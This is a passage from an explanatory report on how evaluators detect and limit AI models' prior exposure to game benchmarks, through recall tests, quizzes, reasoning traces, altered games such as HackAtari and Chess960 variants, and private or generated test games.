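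A model that can't name a game may still have been trained on text about it, such as a walkthrough without pictures. The 0% for the new games is also less informative than it looks, because no model could name an unpublished game, however many similar games were in its training data. The developers had better evidence that the games were new, since they had built them themselves and searched the web for their names, rules and scoring events before release.

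A model can often work out a game's rules from the picture, so a correct answer to the question about mechanics doesn't necessarily show that it memorised them, although *OmniGameArena* treats the question as a test for that. For example, one of the twelve new games is a side-scrolling obstacle course, and anyone who sees a character at one end of a row of obstacles can guess that the aim is to reach the other end without being hit. The BALROG result also suggests that models can infer rules, because the model described all six games correctly but could name only four. To separate memory from inference, a tester could show the same screenshots to people who have never played the games, and count only the questions that the model answers correctly and they don't.

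### Reciting what the screen does not show

A recall test requires a model to supply details that it can't see. *lmgame-Bench* reports such tests for two of its six games, *Super Mario Bros.* and *Ace Attorney*.

*lmgame-Bench* tested six models on *Super Mario Bros.* by shuffling the first ten frames of the opening level and asking each model, 15 times, to put them back in order. The most accurate, OpenAI's o3, scored about 31%, compared with 9% for a random order. Models that ordered the frames better also tended to rank higher at the game, with a correlation of −0.71 on one measure of ordering and −0.38 on another (negative because the best player has rank 1). Neither correlation was statistically significant, and the paper concludes that visual memory was not a major factor in the rankings.

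Six models are too few to support that conclusion, since even a correlation of 0.8 would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. The task is also a doubtful measure of memory. A model could put the frames in order without having seen the game, because Mario mostly moves to the right and a clock on the screen counts down. A model that remembers where every pit is might still do badly at the task because it is bad at comparing ten similar pictures.

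The researchers also asked five models to describe the level in words, then compared each description with one from a fan wiki. They measured similarity with Sentence-BERT, a program that turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical texts score 1. o3's description scored 0.753 against the wiki's description of the first level, but it also scored 0.749 against the second. It had described a typical Mario level, with a Piranha Plant in each pipe, whereas the wiki mentions only Goombas walking between the pipes. This is reasonable evidence that o3 could not recite the level, though it clearly knew the game.

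*Ace Attorney* gave a very different result. The player is a defence lawyer who must find contradictions in witnesses' testimony, and fans have published transcripts of the game. The researchers asked eleven models to write out the evidence lists and cross-examinations from the first two cases. o3's versions scored 0.863 and 0.904 for similarity to the real scripts, while the two real scripts scored 0.599 against each other. So o3 had evidently learned a good deal about both cases.

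Models that came closer to the script also did better in the game. To test whether memory was the reason, the researchers replaced the names of people and evidence with labels such as "Lawyer 1" and "Evidence A", and paraphrased the background and the key contradictions. They also told the models to forget what they knew about the game and to justify every action. The table shows how strongly similarity to the script correlated with results.

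| Test | Correlation with game score | Correlation with rank |
|---|---|---|
| 11 models, original text | 0.773 | −0.911 |
| 6 models, original text | 0.870 | −0.943 |
| 6 models, altered text and instructions | 0.617 | −0.700 |

After the changes, the correlation was 0.617, which is still fairly strong but no longer statistically significant. *lmgame-Bench* reports that the correlation disappeared, but with six models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.95, so the experiment can't show whether memory still helped. The researchers also made several changes at once, which makes it hard to say what caused any fall in the correlation.

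Even the original correlation doesn't prove that memory produced the high scores, because a stronger model is likely both to remember more and to reason better. OpenAI's o1 had the highest game score, 26. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the script slightly more closely than o1 but scored only 6, so knowing the script was not enough for a high score. After the changes, ratings of each model's reasoning predicted the rankings well, which suggests that reasoning mattered a lot. However, the ratings came from o3, which was also one of the players.

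Failure on a recall test is weak evidence that a model has not seen a text. The model may know the plot without being able to recite the text, and developers often train models not to reproduce copyrighted text at length.

The researchers did not run recall tests on *Tetris*, *2048*, *Candy Crush* or *Sokoban*, because these games have so many possible positions that a model is unlikely to have seen the ones in the test. That argument holds for positions, but a model could still have learned general strategy. For example, the standard advice for *2048* is to keep the largest tile in a corner, which helps from almost any position. One of the prompts in *lmgame-Bench* includes this advice, so a model given that prompt would have it even if it had never read about the game.

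### Quizzing the model

A quiz can focus on the facts that matter during play. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of 34 browser adventure games, includes ten questions about five of its games. Human graders found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered none correctly, while GPT-4o showed some knowledge in three answers. Asked what to do on the main street in a Sherlock Holmes game, GPT-4o mentioned a boy and a newspaper but suggested buying the paper in a shop instead of getting it from the boy.

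A right answer proves less if it is easy to guess. One question was about the combination of a padlock in *Camping Room Escape*. A model would guess the answer, 6428, only once in 10,000 tries, so a correct answer would have been almost conclusive evidence of exposure. Neither model got it right. GPT-4o got partial credit on a question about what happens when the player goes to work in a dating game, but anyone might guess that the character earns money. Its three partial answers are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, although the boy with the newspaper would be harder to guess.

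Wrong answers show only that the model didn't know those particular facts, or couldn't produce them when asked that way. Claude's ten wrong answers make it unlikely that it had memorised walkthroughs of the five games, but they are not evidence about the other 29 games.

With the same harness, GPT-4o still played slightly worse than Claude, completing 4.56% of the milestones in all 34 games to Claude's 6.59%. Neither model finished a game. These are the results for the three games that GPT-4o had shown some knowledge of.

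| Game | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| *Sherlock Holmes: The Tea Shop Murder Mystery* | 0% | 0% |
| *Camping Room Escape* | 11.0% | 22.2% |
| *Pico Sim Date* | 0.5% | 0.9% |

So GPT-4o got no visible benefit from what it knew. But the two models differ in many other ways, so GPT-4o might have done even worse without that knowledge.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out a trace of their reasoning before they act, and it sometimes contains facts the tester never supplied. The best-known example comes from the first two ARC benchmarks, which consist of puzzles on coloured grids. People see the colours, while a language model receives each one as a number from 0 to 9.

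ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think with a prompt that did not mention ARC or which colour each number stood for. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model still matched numbers to colours correctly in its reasoning, writing "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". A model that knew the ten colours but had to guess their numbers would get both right once in 90 tries on average.

This is strong evidence that Gemini's training data included material about ARC. Many of the benchmark's puzzles have been public since 2019, so it isn't evidence that the model had seen the test puzzles, which ARC Prize keeps private. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests a more serious problem, that leading models have trained on so many similar puzzles that they have little left to work out during the test. The colour code is consistent with that explanation, but also with ordinary pretraining on web pages about ARC. The paper leaves open whether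 the exposure was accidental or deliberate.

Claude Fable 5's early mention of Oak's Parcel in its notes on *Pokémon FireRed* is evidence of the same kind. Traces have two advantages over a quiz. The tester doesn't have to think of the right question in advance, and the knowledge appears during play, where it could affect the score.

A trace without such facts is much less informative, since a model may use what it knows without writing it down. Testers also don't always see the reasoning. GPT-5.5 did not return its traces in ARC Prize's standard tests, so ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* relied on separate runs, with a set-up designed to make the model explain itself. The model may have played differently in those runs than in the ones that produced its official score.

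### Knowing what to do and doing it

Knowledge of a game can raise a model's score only if the model uses it. Paglieri and colleagues found that models often didn't use what they knew, and called this the knowing-doing gap. They gave seven models a short quiz on beginner mistakes in *NetHack*, then checked whether the models made those mistakes in play.

The quiz was a poor guide to how the models would behave. GPT-4o answered all five questions correctly, including that rotten food can kill the player and that climbing the stairs on the first level ends the game at once. In play, it ate rotten food and climbed those stairs. Gemini 1.5 Flash failed to answer that the player can choke by eating too much, but it avoided overeating in play.

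One likely reason is that a quiz question makes clear which fact is needed. During play, the model has to recognize, without being asked, that the food it is about to eat is a kind it could identify as dangerous in a quiz, while also dealing with the map and the monsters. But failing to recall the right fact can't be the whole explanation, because some models' characters died of overeating even though the prompt included a warning about it.

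*FlashAdventure* tested how much knowledge helps when a model receives it at the right moment. The paper split walkthroughs of two games into hints and gave them to Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it got stuck. In the Sherlock Holmes game, Claude reached one milestone in 1,000 turns without hints and every milestone in 758 turns with them. In *Computer Office Escape*, it didn't reach even the first milestone with a hint every 50 turns, because it couldn't match the complicated visual patterns the game required.

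Two games are a small sample, but the difference between them makes sense. A walkthrough helps much more when the hard part of a game is deciding what to do next than when it is seeing what is on the screen. The same amount of exposure could therefore ruin one game as a test and hardly affect another.

The value of exposure also depends on the model. Claude's training data presumably included walkthroughs of *Pokémon Red* from the start, but Claude didn't finish the game until May 2026. A post from that month, *on getting unstuck*, credits steady improvement in memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision, along with better tools. A model that can keep track of its position and plans can make better use of a remembered walkthrough. Tests on famous games may therefore become more contaminated as models improve, even if the training data about those games stays the same.

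### When familiarity misleads

Prior knowledge can also make a model play worse. In *Pokémon Red* and *Blue*, certain guards accept a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, *FireRed* and *LeafGreen*, they want tea, which doesn't exist in the original games. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model family, describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro spent many hours in *Blue* looking for the tea. Someone quizzing the model on Pokémon might have marked the tea as correct, because it is correct for the remakes.

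For the second run, Zhang prompted Gemini to play as if it were completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. This was partly to prevent such mistakes and partly to get a cleaner test of its reasoning. The second run was faster, but Zhang had also improved the harness, so it isn't clear how much the instruction helped. A prompt can't erase what a model has learned, and the model may keep using that knowledge without mentioning it.

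Claude correctly knew that Route 4 in *Pokémon Red* leads to Cerulean City, but this knowledge misled it. A large cave, Mt. Moon, divides Route 4 in two, and the player has to go through the cave to get from one part to the other. Claude sometimes looked for a nonexistent way around the cave along Route 4. Its second run got stuck in a loop because of this, according to *so how well is claude playing pokemon*, a 2025 post on LessWrong.

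Hershey found that Claude's knowledge of the game often hurt more than it helped, so he told the model to trust its notes instead. But according to the LessWrong post, the first run ended after the notes had filled up with false statements that kept Claude exploring the southern wall of Cerulean City.

Models have also mistaken new games for old ones. In May 2026, ARC Prize studied 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at its unfamiliar puzzle games. The models repeatedly explained what they saw in terms of *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Sokoban* and other well-known games, then wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. GPT-5.5 treated one game about combinations of keys as *Breakout*. In another, it correctly noticed that movements were mirrored, but kept considering *Tetris*, *Frogger* and *Pong* instead of building on this. ARC Prize's Kamradt describes similar cases in Push to Talk's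 *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, in which models thought they were playing *Battleships* or *Pac-Man*.

ARC Prize doesn't say how many of the 160 attempts failed for this reason. More often, it found that the models could identify what a button did but not how that helped them reach the goal. The finding about false analogies may also be out of date. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that the newer model turned unfamiliar mechanics into useful working models of the games.

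Familiarity can hurt a model's score as well as help it, so a tester who finds that a model knows a game can't assume that its score is too high. The model might have finished *Blue* sooner if it had never read about *FireRed*.

### What outsiders cannot establish

Outsiders who can't see the training data can sometimes still prove that a model has been exposed to a game. If the model gives the right combination for a padlock in the game, and neither the prompt nor the screen contains it, the model must have learned it earlier. Outsiders can't prove that a model hasn't been exposed, because a question they didn't ask might have shown that it had.

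Quiz answers also can't show whether a model learned something in ordinary pretraining or in targeted training, because they could be the same either way.

Domain-specific overfitting is even harder to detect. A model trained only on lookalikes of the test games would not recognise the games' titles or recite their scripts or combinations. Its results on the recognition, recall and quiz tests would look like those of a model new to the benchmark, even though its developers had prepared it thoroughly.

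Testers therefore have to ask the companies. Kamradt told Push to Talk that ARC Prize always asks companies whether they have explicitly trained on ARC, and if so how, so it can at least be open about their answers. ARC Prize has no way to check those answers.

An independent auditor with access to a company's training data could search it for a game's title, script and walkthroughs, and for generated lookalikes of the game. This would answer many questions about what the model had seen, but the search could miss paraphrased guides and unlabelled pictures, and it wouldn't show how much the material had raised the score. To measure that directly, the developer would have to train a second model without the material and compare the two, which would be extremely expensive for a leading model. Changing the game and seeing how far the score falls is much cheaper, and outsiders can do it.

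## Changing a familiar game to see whether the skill survives

Knowing a lot about a game does not always raise a model's score, as with GPT-4o in *NetHack*. To find out how much a score depends on familiarity, evaluators change the game and measure how much the score falls. If they move the key card in a Pokémon game to another room, a model that found it only because it had read a walkthrough should do much worse, while a model that searches every room should hardly be affected.

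This method requires a game that the model already plays well, because a model that fails at the original has no score to lose.

### Four things to change

| Change | Example | What a drop may show |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Draw keys as lava | The agent relied on how things look |
| Layout | Shuffle the back row of pieces in chess | The agent relied on known positions or routes |
| Rules | Make the enemies in a maze move faster | The agent learned responses that suit only the old rules |
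| Goal | Let Black win by capturing every white piece | The agent kept pursuing the old aim |

Many real variants change several of these at once. The goal in the last row comes from the chess variant Horde, which also gives White 36 pawns and no king. If an agent does badly at Horde, the score alone doesn't show which change was responsible.

Changes in appearance are the easiest to isolate. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026), an agent learned a game by trial and error while a vision-language model picked out the moments of play most worth learning from. The researchers altered only the pictures given to the vision-language model. When those pictures showed keys as lava, or replaced every object with an abstract pattern, the agent learned more slowly and succeeded less often. The agent's own task had not changed, so the drop must have come from the vision-language model doing worse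 with unfamiliar pictures.

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe as a game in which players pick numbers from 1 to 9 and try to collect three that add up to 15. The two games are equivalent because the numbers can be arranged on a tic-tac-toe grid so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. Each model played 100 games under each version of the rules, and the disguise made little difference to the results. But the models' reasoning showed that they often recognised tic-tac-toe from the rules, and could then have used positions they had memorised. The similar results are therefore weak evidence that memory played no part.

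### Subtracting the added difficulty

An altered game may also be harder for everyone. Evaluators can estimate the added difficulty by giving both versions to players who have never played either.

| Player | Original game | Altered game | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| People new to both versions | 75 | 70 | 5 |

The drop beyond the added difficulty is

(80 − 50) − (75 − 70) = 25 points

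Statisticians call this a difference in differences. It depends on several assumptions.

- *The change adds as much difficulty for the model as for people.* This often fails for changes of appearance. The new textures in Dubey and colleagues' experiment, for example, slowed people down but not the agent.
- *The people have no earlier experience to help or hinder them.* Different people should play each version, or half of them should start with the altered one. Otherwise practice on the original makes the altered game look easier than it is.
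- *A point means the same anywhere on the scale.* Suppose a weak model falls from 20 to 10 while people fall from 75 to 50. The subtraction gives −15, as if the model had coped better than people, yet it lost half its score and they lost a third.
- *The scores are precise enough.* If each score is the percentage of 100 separate games that the player won, the 95% confidence interval for the 25 points runs from about 7 to 43.

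Even if all of these hold, it doesn't follow that 25 of the model's original 80 points came from memory. The model may have misunderstood the new instructions, or it may have used some remembered facts in the altered game too.

A program can also serve as the comparison player. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on two sets of *Sokoban* levels with the same rules. Gemini 3 Flash won 68% of its runs on levels generated by a program, but only 4% on levels designed by people. A conventional search program also fell, from 40% to 0%, so the human-designed levels were evidently much harder, and Gemini's drop alone doesn't show that it had memorised the generated levels. Gemini's drop was 24 points larger than the search program's, but that difference means little because the search program could not fall below zero.

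### Atari games with the cars stopped

Many Atari cartridges came with extra modes and difficulty settings, which AI researchers could use as altered versions of the games. They designed neither the original games nor these variations.

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN on the default versions of four games for 50 million frames, then tested it on other modes without further training. For comparison, they trained networks from scratch on each altered version for the same number of frames. The table gives average scores for four of the nine altered versions.

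| Game | Change | Trained on the default version | Trained on the altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway* | Cars vary their speed | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| *Breakout* | Bricks stay hidden until hit | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| *Space Invaders* | Shields move from side to side | 258.9 | 753.6 |
| *Hero* | Play starts at level 5 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 |

The last column shows that DQN could learn to do better at the altered games, so their difficulty can't fully explain the low scores. But the specialist network had 50 million frames of practice on the altered version, while the default network had none. The gap between their scores is therefore larger than the effect of unfamiliarity alone.

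Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, dealt with the problem of difficulty by making the games easier. Their software, introduced in *HackAtari* (2024), overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs and offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars.

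In *Pong*, another variation freezes the opponent's paddle after it has returned the ball. Many agents played worse, even though this change should make the game easier. The opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can use it to judge the ball's height. An agent that learned this shortcut misses when the paddle stops moving. Tools that highlight which parts of the screen influence an agent had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

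The researchers trained agents for 200 million frames with sticky actions, then compared them with people on 15 games, using one variation of each. IMPALA coped best among the agents that learned directly from the screen, but it still lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

The human players were volunteers recruited online, at least eight for each game. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. Their scores rose clearly in 13 games, fell slightly in *Bank Heist*, and fell more in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the variation changes the maze. The agents' scores in *Ms. Pac-Man* fell even further.

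The design somewhat favors people. They all played the altered version last, so some of their improvement may be due to practice, and they could keep learning during the test while the agents could not. Blüml and colleagues also chose the 15 games partly because most agents did badly on the altered versions, so the results exaggerate how often a change will make an agent fail. But a road without moving traffic can hardly be more difficult to cross, so an agent that fails there has learned something much narrower than avoiding cars.

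Some of the agents received a list of the objects on the screen and their positions instead of the raw picture. As expected, changes of colour hardly affected them, but most changes to the gameplay still lowered their scores considerably. Agents that choose their moves with decision trees held up better, losing less than 30% of their score in 9 of the 15 games. An agent's fragility therefore comes partly from how it perceives a game, and much of the rest comes from what it has learned to do.

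Each of these agents started untrained and learned a single game. NYU Tandon describes the same weakness in reinforcement learning generally: even shifting the colours or positions on a screen can make a trained agent useless. Language models are trained on text about thousands of games, so the Atari results are a poor guide to how they will perform when a game is changed.

### Chess with the pieces moved

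Chess is useful for testing language models because a program can check whether each move is legal and how good it is. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether various four-move openings were legal. It was right 87.8% of the time in ordinary chess. When the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, its accuracy fell to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

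GPT-4 named the new starting squares correctly every time, so it had registered the change. The researchers had chosen openings that were legal in one version and illegal in the other. If GPT-4 had simply judged them by the old layout, it would have been wrong whenever its judgement of ordinary chess was right, and would have scored about 12%. Its actual score was higher, so it apparently took some account of the new layout but could not follow the moves reliably from it.

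The swapped layout is one of the starting positions in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back row. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) used Chess960 to test a much smaller network. The researchers had trained it themselves on about 526 million positions, so they could be sure which positions were new to it. Its moves were legal in every ordinary test position and in 96.5% of the Chess960 starting positions. Even on boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal.

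The quality of its moves fell further. The network chose the same move as the chess program Stockfish in 56.3% of ordinary positions, 22.7% of Chess960 starting positions and 2.0% of the boards full of knights. The Chess960 figure probably exaggerates the decline, because several opening moves are often about equally good. Starting positions also vary in complexity, as *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) argues, so the result can depend on which ones a tester uses. Still, the experiment shows that a network can apply the rules it has learned to strange positions even if much of its strategy doesn't carry over.

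*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested large commercial models on three sets of 500 chess positions. The first set contained well-known positions that each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players. The second contained less familiar positions, which came from ten random moves by each side and did not appear in the database. The third contained the strangest positions, in which a program had placed the pieces at random. The table shows how often the models proposed an illegal move.

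| Model | Well-known positions | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal thinking | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

The GPT-5 rows count moves written in a different notation from the other two. Claude's 72.0% is partly due to a length limit that cut off 40% of its responses to the randomly placed pieces. Of the responses that weren't cut off, 54.3% were illegal.

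Pleiss and colleagues argue that these errors are better evidence of dependence on familiar positions than weak moves are. Anyone may struggle to find a good move on a strange board, but the rules stay the same, so a player who knows them should slow down rather than break them.

Random placement also, however, put the player to move in check in 54% of positions, compared with 0.4% of the well-known ones. Being in check rules out most moves, and a model that overlooks it will probably choose an illegal one. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the randomly placed positions where it was in check, but in 0.9% of the other randomly placed positions. Its remaining weakness was therefore mostly in noticing or answering checks. Without a human comparison, nobody can say how much of that weakness was due to unfamiliarity.

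Whether reasoning narrows the gap between familiar and unfamiliar positions also depends on how one measures it. Pleiss and colleagues scored each move by how much worse it was than Stockfish's choice, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's average loss was about 16 times as high for randomly placed pieces as for well-known positions. With moderate reasoning, it was about 25 times as high. They take this increase as a sign that reasoning mainly helps models use what they have memorised. But the difference between the two losses fell by almost two thirds, from about 795 to 287.

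The newest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested in March 2026 with extended thinking switched off. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models. GPT-5 improved a lot with more reasoning, which suggests that the error rates in the first three rows are a poor guide to what current models can do when they have time to think.

Kaggle Game Arena tried a milder change by adding a second chess ranking, in which each game begins from one of 20 popular openings (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Game Arena*). The models, which dated from February 2026 or earlier, came in much the same order as in the first. This shows that the leaders did not owe their places to one favourite opening. But players have written about all 20 at length, so the test can't show how the models would do in unfamiliar positions.

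### Confusion, habit or memory

When a score falls by more than the added difficulty explains, the model may have misunderstood the new instructions. Wu and colleagues' question about the starting squares is one way to check for this. For SET, a card game in which players look for three cards that match or differ in the right ways, they changed one rule and asked GPT-4 whether three given cards made a valid set. It answered correctly 96% of the time, but its score on finding the third card to complete a set fell from 100% under the original rule to 61%.

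So GPT-4 mostly understood the new rule, though the altered task may also have been harder. In the normal game, any two cards determine the third. The new rule allows two possible numbers on the third card, so the model has more to check. The researchers did not test people on either version.

Evaluators can also reword the instructions and repeat the test. *GENSTRAT* (2026), which tests language models on generated strategy games, did this after finding faults in its rulebooks. The researchers gave models the same prompt with and without a clarification of one unclear sentence, to see whether it changed how they played. They also replayed 542 matches with the corrected rulebooks and software, using the same deals as before. If a clearer rulebook restored a model's score on an altered game, the original drop would be weak evidence that the model had relied on memory.

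A model that understands the change may still play out of habit. An experienced driver in a country that drives on the other side of the road knows the rule but sometimes looks the wrong way. Letting the model practice helps to distinguish habit from a lack of general skill, because a habit should fade fairly quickly. Wu and colleagues found something like this in arithmetic. GPT-4 got 38.6% of two-digit additions right in base 9, a number system without the digit 9, but 88.4% after seeing 16 worked examples, so it evidently already had most of what it needed.

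In a game, the equivalent is to let the agent play a few rounds of the altered version before scoring it. SpireZero recovered only partly from a game update even after long retraining, so it had much more to relearn than a few habits. If a model has understood the rules and had some practice but still does far worse than expected from the control players' results, the most likely explanation is that it depends on remembered solutions.

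### When the variants are published too

Once an altered game is published, developers can train agents on it as easily as on the original. Wu and colleagues released their prompts and the models' answers in 2023, and anyone can download the HackAtari variations. An agent trained on the versions with stopped cars and frozen paddles would pass the test without having learned to handle changes in general.

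Blüml and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They think many variations would help if agents train only on the original games, since an agent that copes with every variation has probably learned the real task. But a tester can't enforce that condition on a language model whose training data is secret. It is safer to choose the changes after the developer finishes training the model, and to keep them private until the test is over.

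## Building tests from new, private and generated games

When evaluators alter a game, a model trained on the original can still use most of what it learned. Evaluators can instead build entirely new games and protect them by keeping them private, replacing them when they leak, or both.

A set of test games is public if anyone can download it. Testers use a semi-private set only on models they access through a company's servers, and they keep a fully private set under their own control.

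### Copies of popular games

Ying and colleagues wanted to test models on games people choose to play, but copyright, incompatible software and the models' slow reactions made this impractical. Their February 2026 platform, AI GameStore, rebuilds popular games instead. They produced the first 100 games as follows.

1. They took the top 100 games in five App Store categories in 15 countries, which makes 7,500 chart places, and added 500 independent games from Steam.
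2. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked out games that people could play within a few minutes, that would work in JavaScript and that could produce a numerical score. It also rejected games that need specialist knowledge, such as poker. This left 100.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a version of each game from a description, then fixed the bugs that automated tests found.
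5. A researcher played each game and told the model in plain language what to change. This took 4.7 rounds on average, and a finished game took about 30 minutes in all.

Ying and colleagues published ten of the games and kept the other 90 private. They recruited 106 people online to play ten games each. Each game had only ten or eleven human players on average, so the human scores are rough.

The best of seven models reached 8.5% of the human median. This figure is a geometric mean, which multiplies the 100 scores together and takes the hundredth root. The researchers first set the human median in each game to 100 and raised any score below 1 to 1, since a single zero would have made the whole result zero. The models made almost no progress in 30% to 40% of the games. Suppose a model scores 1 in 35 games and 27 in each of the other 65. Its geometric mean is

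1^0.35 × 27^0.65 ≈ 8.5

The ordinary average of the same scores is about 18. If the minimum score were set at 0.1 instead of 1, the geometric mean would drop to 3.8. The models were far behind people by any of these measures, but the figure depends a good deal on how the researchers treated near-zero scores.

All seven models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current models. During 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games rose from under 1% to 100%, so newer models may well have improved on AI GameStore too.

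Whether a rebuilt popular game is new is debatable. Ying and colleagues asked people to compare clips of the rebuilt games with clips of the originals and of unrelated games. On average, people rated the similarity of the mechanics at 85.6 to the originals and 16.8 to the unrelated games. For appearance, the averages were 79.7 and 11.5. The code and levels are new, so a model can't use a memorised route, but general advice on how to play the original probably still works.

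Human players have this advantage too. Every source game was popular, and some of the 106 participants may have spent hours on the originals. Familiar rules can't explain the models' low scores, because familiarity should have raised them. It would be a bigger problem if a model did well. Evaluators could then compare its scores on the faithful copies with its scores on variants that add a new mechanic, which can be made with the same software.

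### Games that a language model invents

In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 language model invent 1,000 two-player games and write their rulebooks and code. They discarded the games that crashed, never ended or needed too much computation.

They then trained an opponent for each remaining game by having a program play against itself for a million steps, saving four versions along the way. They kept a game only if one version beat another more than 80% of the time, and used the weaker of the two as the language models' opponent, which guaranteed that a better player could win. The finished benchmark, gg-bench, has 126 games.

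In May 2025, o1 had the highest win rate, at 36%. The other two reasoning models won 31% and 33% of their games, while four models that answered without extended reasoning won 7% to 10%. o1 may have had an advantage because it wrote the games, but its lead over the other reasoning models was within the margin of error.

An invented game can still closely resemble an old one. In *Isolation*, one of the gg-bench games, players take turns claiming squares in a row of 13, and nobody may claim a square next to one already taken. The player who leaves the other without a move wins. The first player can always win by claiming the middle square and then mirroring each of the opponent's moves. This strategy is standard in mathematical puzzles, so a model could have learned how to win without ever training on *Isolation*.

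The filters also changed the mix of games. Number games rose from 20% of the original thousand to 37% of the final set, while combat games fell from 31% to 9%, probably because their rules are harder to describe and program. The benchmark therefore partly reflects which games o1 could program reliably in 2025, and these may have little in common with the games people like to play.

Verma and colleagues published their games, so developers can train on them, but anyone can generate new ones to replace them. Writing all 1,000 games cost $1,162, or about $9 for each game kept. Testing o1 on the final set cost $2,547, more than twice as much, though the figure for writing the games leaves out the cost of training the opponents. Developers can also run the generator themselves, as they could with Pell's public generator, and training on thousands of generated games would be domain-specific overfitting.

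Another way to produce games with little effort is to write them in a description language, a compact notation that a game engine can run. A single line can specify that a key disappears when the player touches it. GVGAI-LLM, the benchmark from Li and colleagues, uses such a language for 118 arcade-style games and translates the rules into English for the models. GPT-4o-mini won about 10% of its runs and never beat 477 of the 540 levels.

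In *Boulderdash*, where careless digging can trap the player under rocks, none of the nine language models tested won a run. A search program that had won an international competition won 56% of its runs. The test did not include the strongest models of 2026, which may be able to win.

GVGAI-LLM's supply of games is unlimited in principle, but the 118 in the test are public and many imitate existing games. The benchmark would protect against exposure only if evaluators regularly wrote new games and kept them private until the test.

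### Hiding part of the game

Testers can also publish most of a game and hide the rest. Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026) did this in *Cards Against Contamination* with TCG-Bench, a two-player card game they designed. Anyone can download a set of practice cards and the engine, which handles turns, attacks and victory. The researchers keep the 30 test cards private and can replace them after a leak without rewriting the engine.

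The models' opponent picks its moves by Monte Carlo search, as the Stanford competition's programs did. The researchers make it stronger by increasing the number of random trial games it plays for each possible move. The 17 models' average win rate fell from 35.8% with one trial game per move to 2.5% with 1,000. A test with an adjustable opponent can stay difficult as models improve.

Alrashed and colleagues also measured the effect of targeted training. They trained a small model, SmolLM3-3B, on 10,000 examples, including 2,000 from expert play at the game. Its win rate rose from 16% to 30%, although the examples did not include the exact games in the test.

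Some of that gain may have come from learning the answer format. When a model did not mark its move correctly, the test software played a random move, so better formatting alone could have raised the score. A second copy trained only on the 8,000 unrelated examples would have helped separate the effect of formatting from that of better play.

The researchers present this result as a reason to keep the cards private. It also points to a weakness in their design, because hiding the cards prevents task-specific overfitting but not domain-specific overfitting. Developers can still use the public engine to produce millions of practice games with other cards.

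Replacing the cards may also make scores from before and after the change hard to compare. Alrashed and colleagues expect the scores to remain comparable, but their two existing sets of cards differ greatly in difficulty. Against an opponent that used two trial games per move, Qwen3-235B won about 33% of games with the private cards and 19% with the public ones. After a replacement, testers would have to rerun the old models to find out whether newer ones had improved.

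VideoGameBench, which Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether models can finish ten popular games from the 1990s. The names of three are secret, so developers can't prepare for those games in particular. But if the three are as popular as the other seven, models have probably been trained on text about them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the original tests, completed 0.48% of the benchmark.

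| Test | What stays secret | How testers can replace games | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI GameStore | 90 of the first 100 games | Rebuild other popular games or add variants | 30 minutes per game, plus human players |
| gg-bench | Nothing | Generate a new set | About $9 per usable game, plus training opponents |
| TCG-Bench | 30 cards | Design new cards | Running old models again |
| GVGAI-LLM | Nothing | Write new rules or levels | Little, but the language limits variety |
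| VideoGameBench | Three titles | Choose other old games | Finding suitable games |

### Learning how an unfamiliar world works

Most of these tests include an explanation of how the game works. AI GameStore puts a description in every prompt, gg-bench supplies the rulebook, and GVGAI-LLM repeats the rules at every turn, usually without a record of earlier moves. A model can therefore do well by following instructions, even if it would be slow to work out the rules itself.

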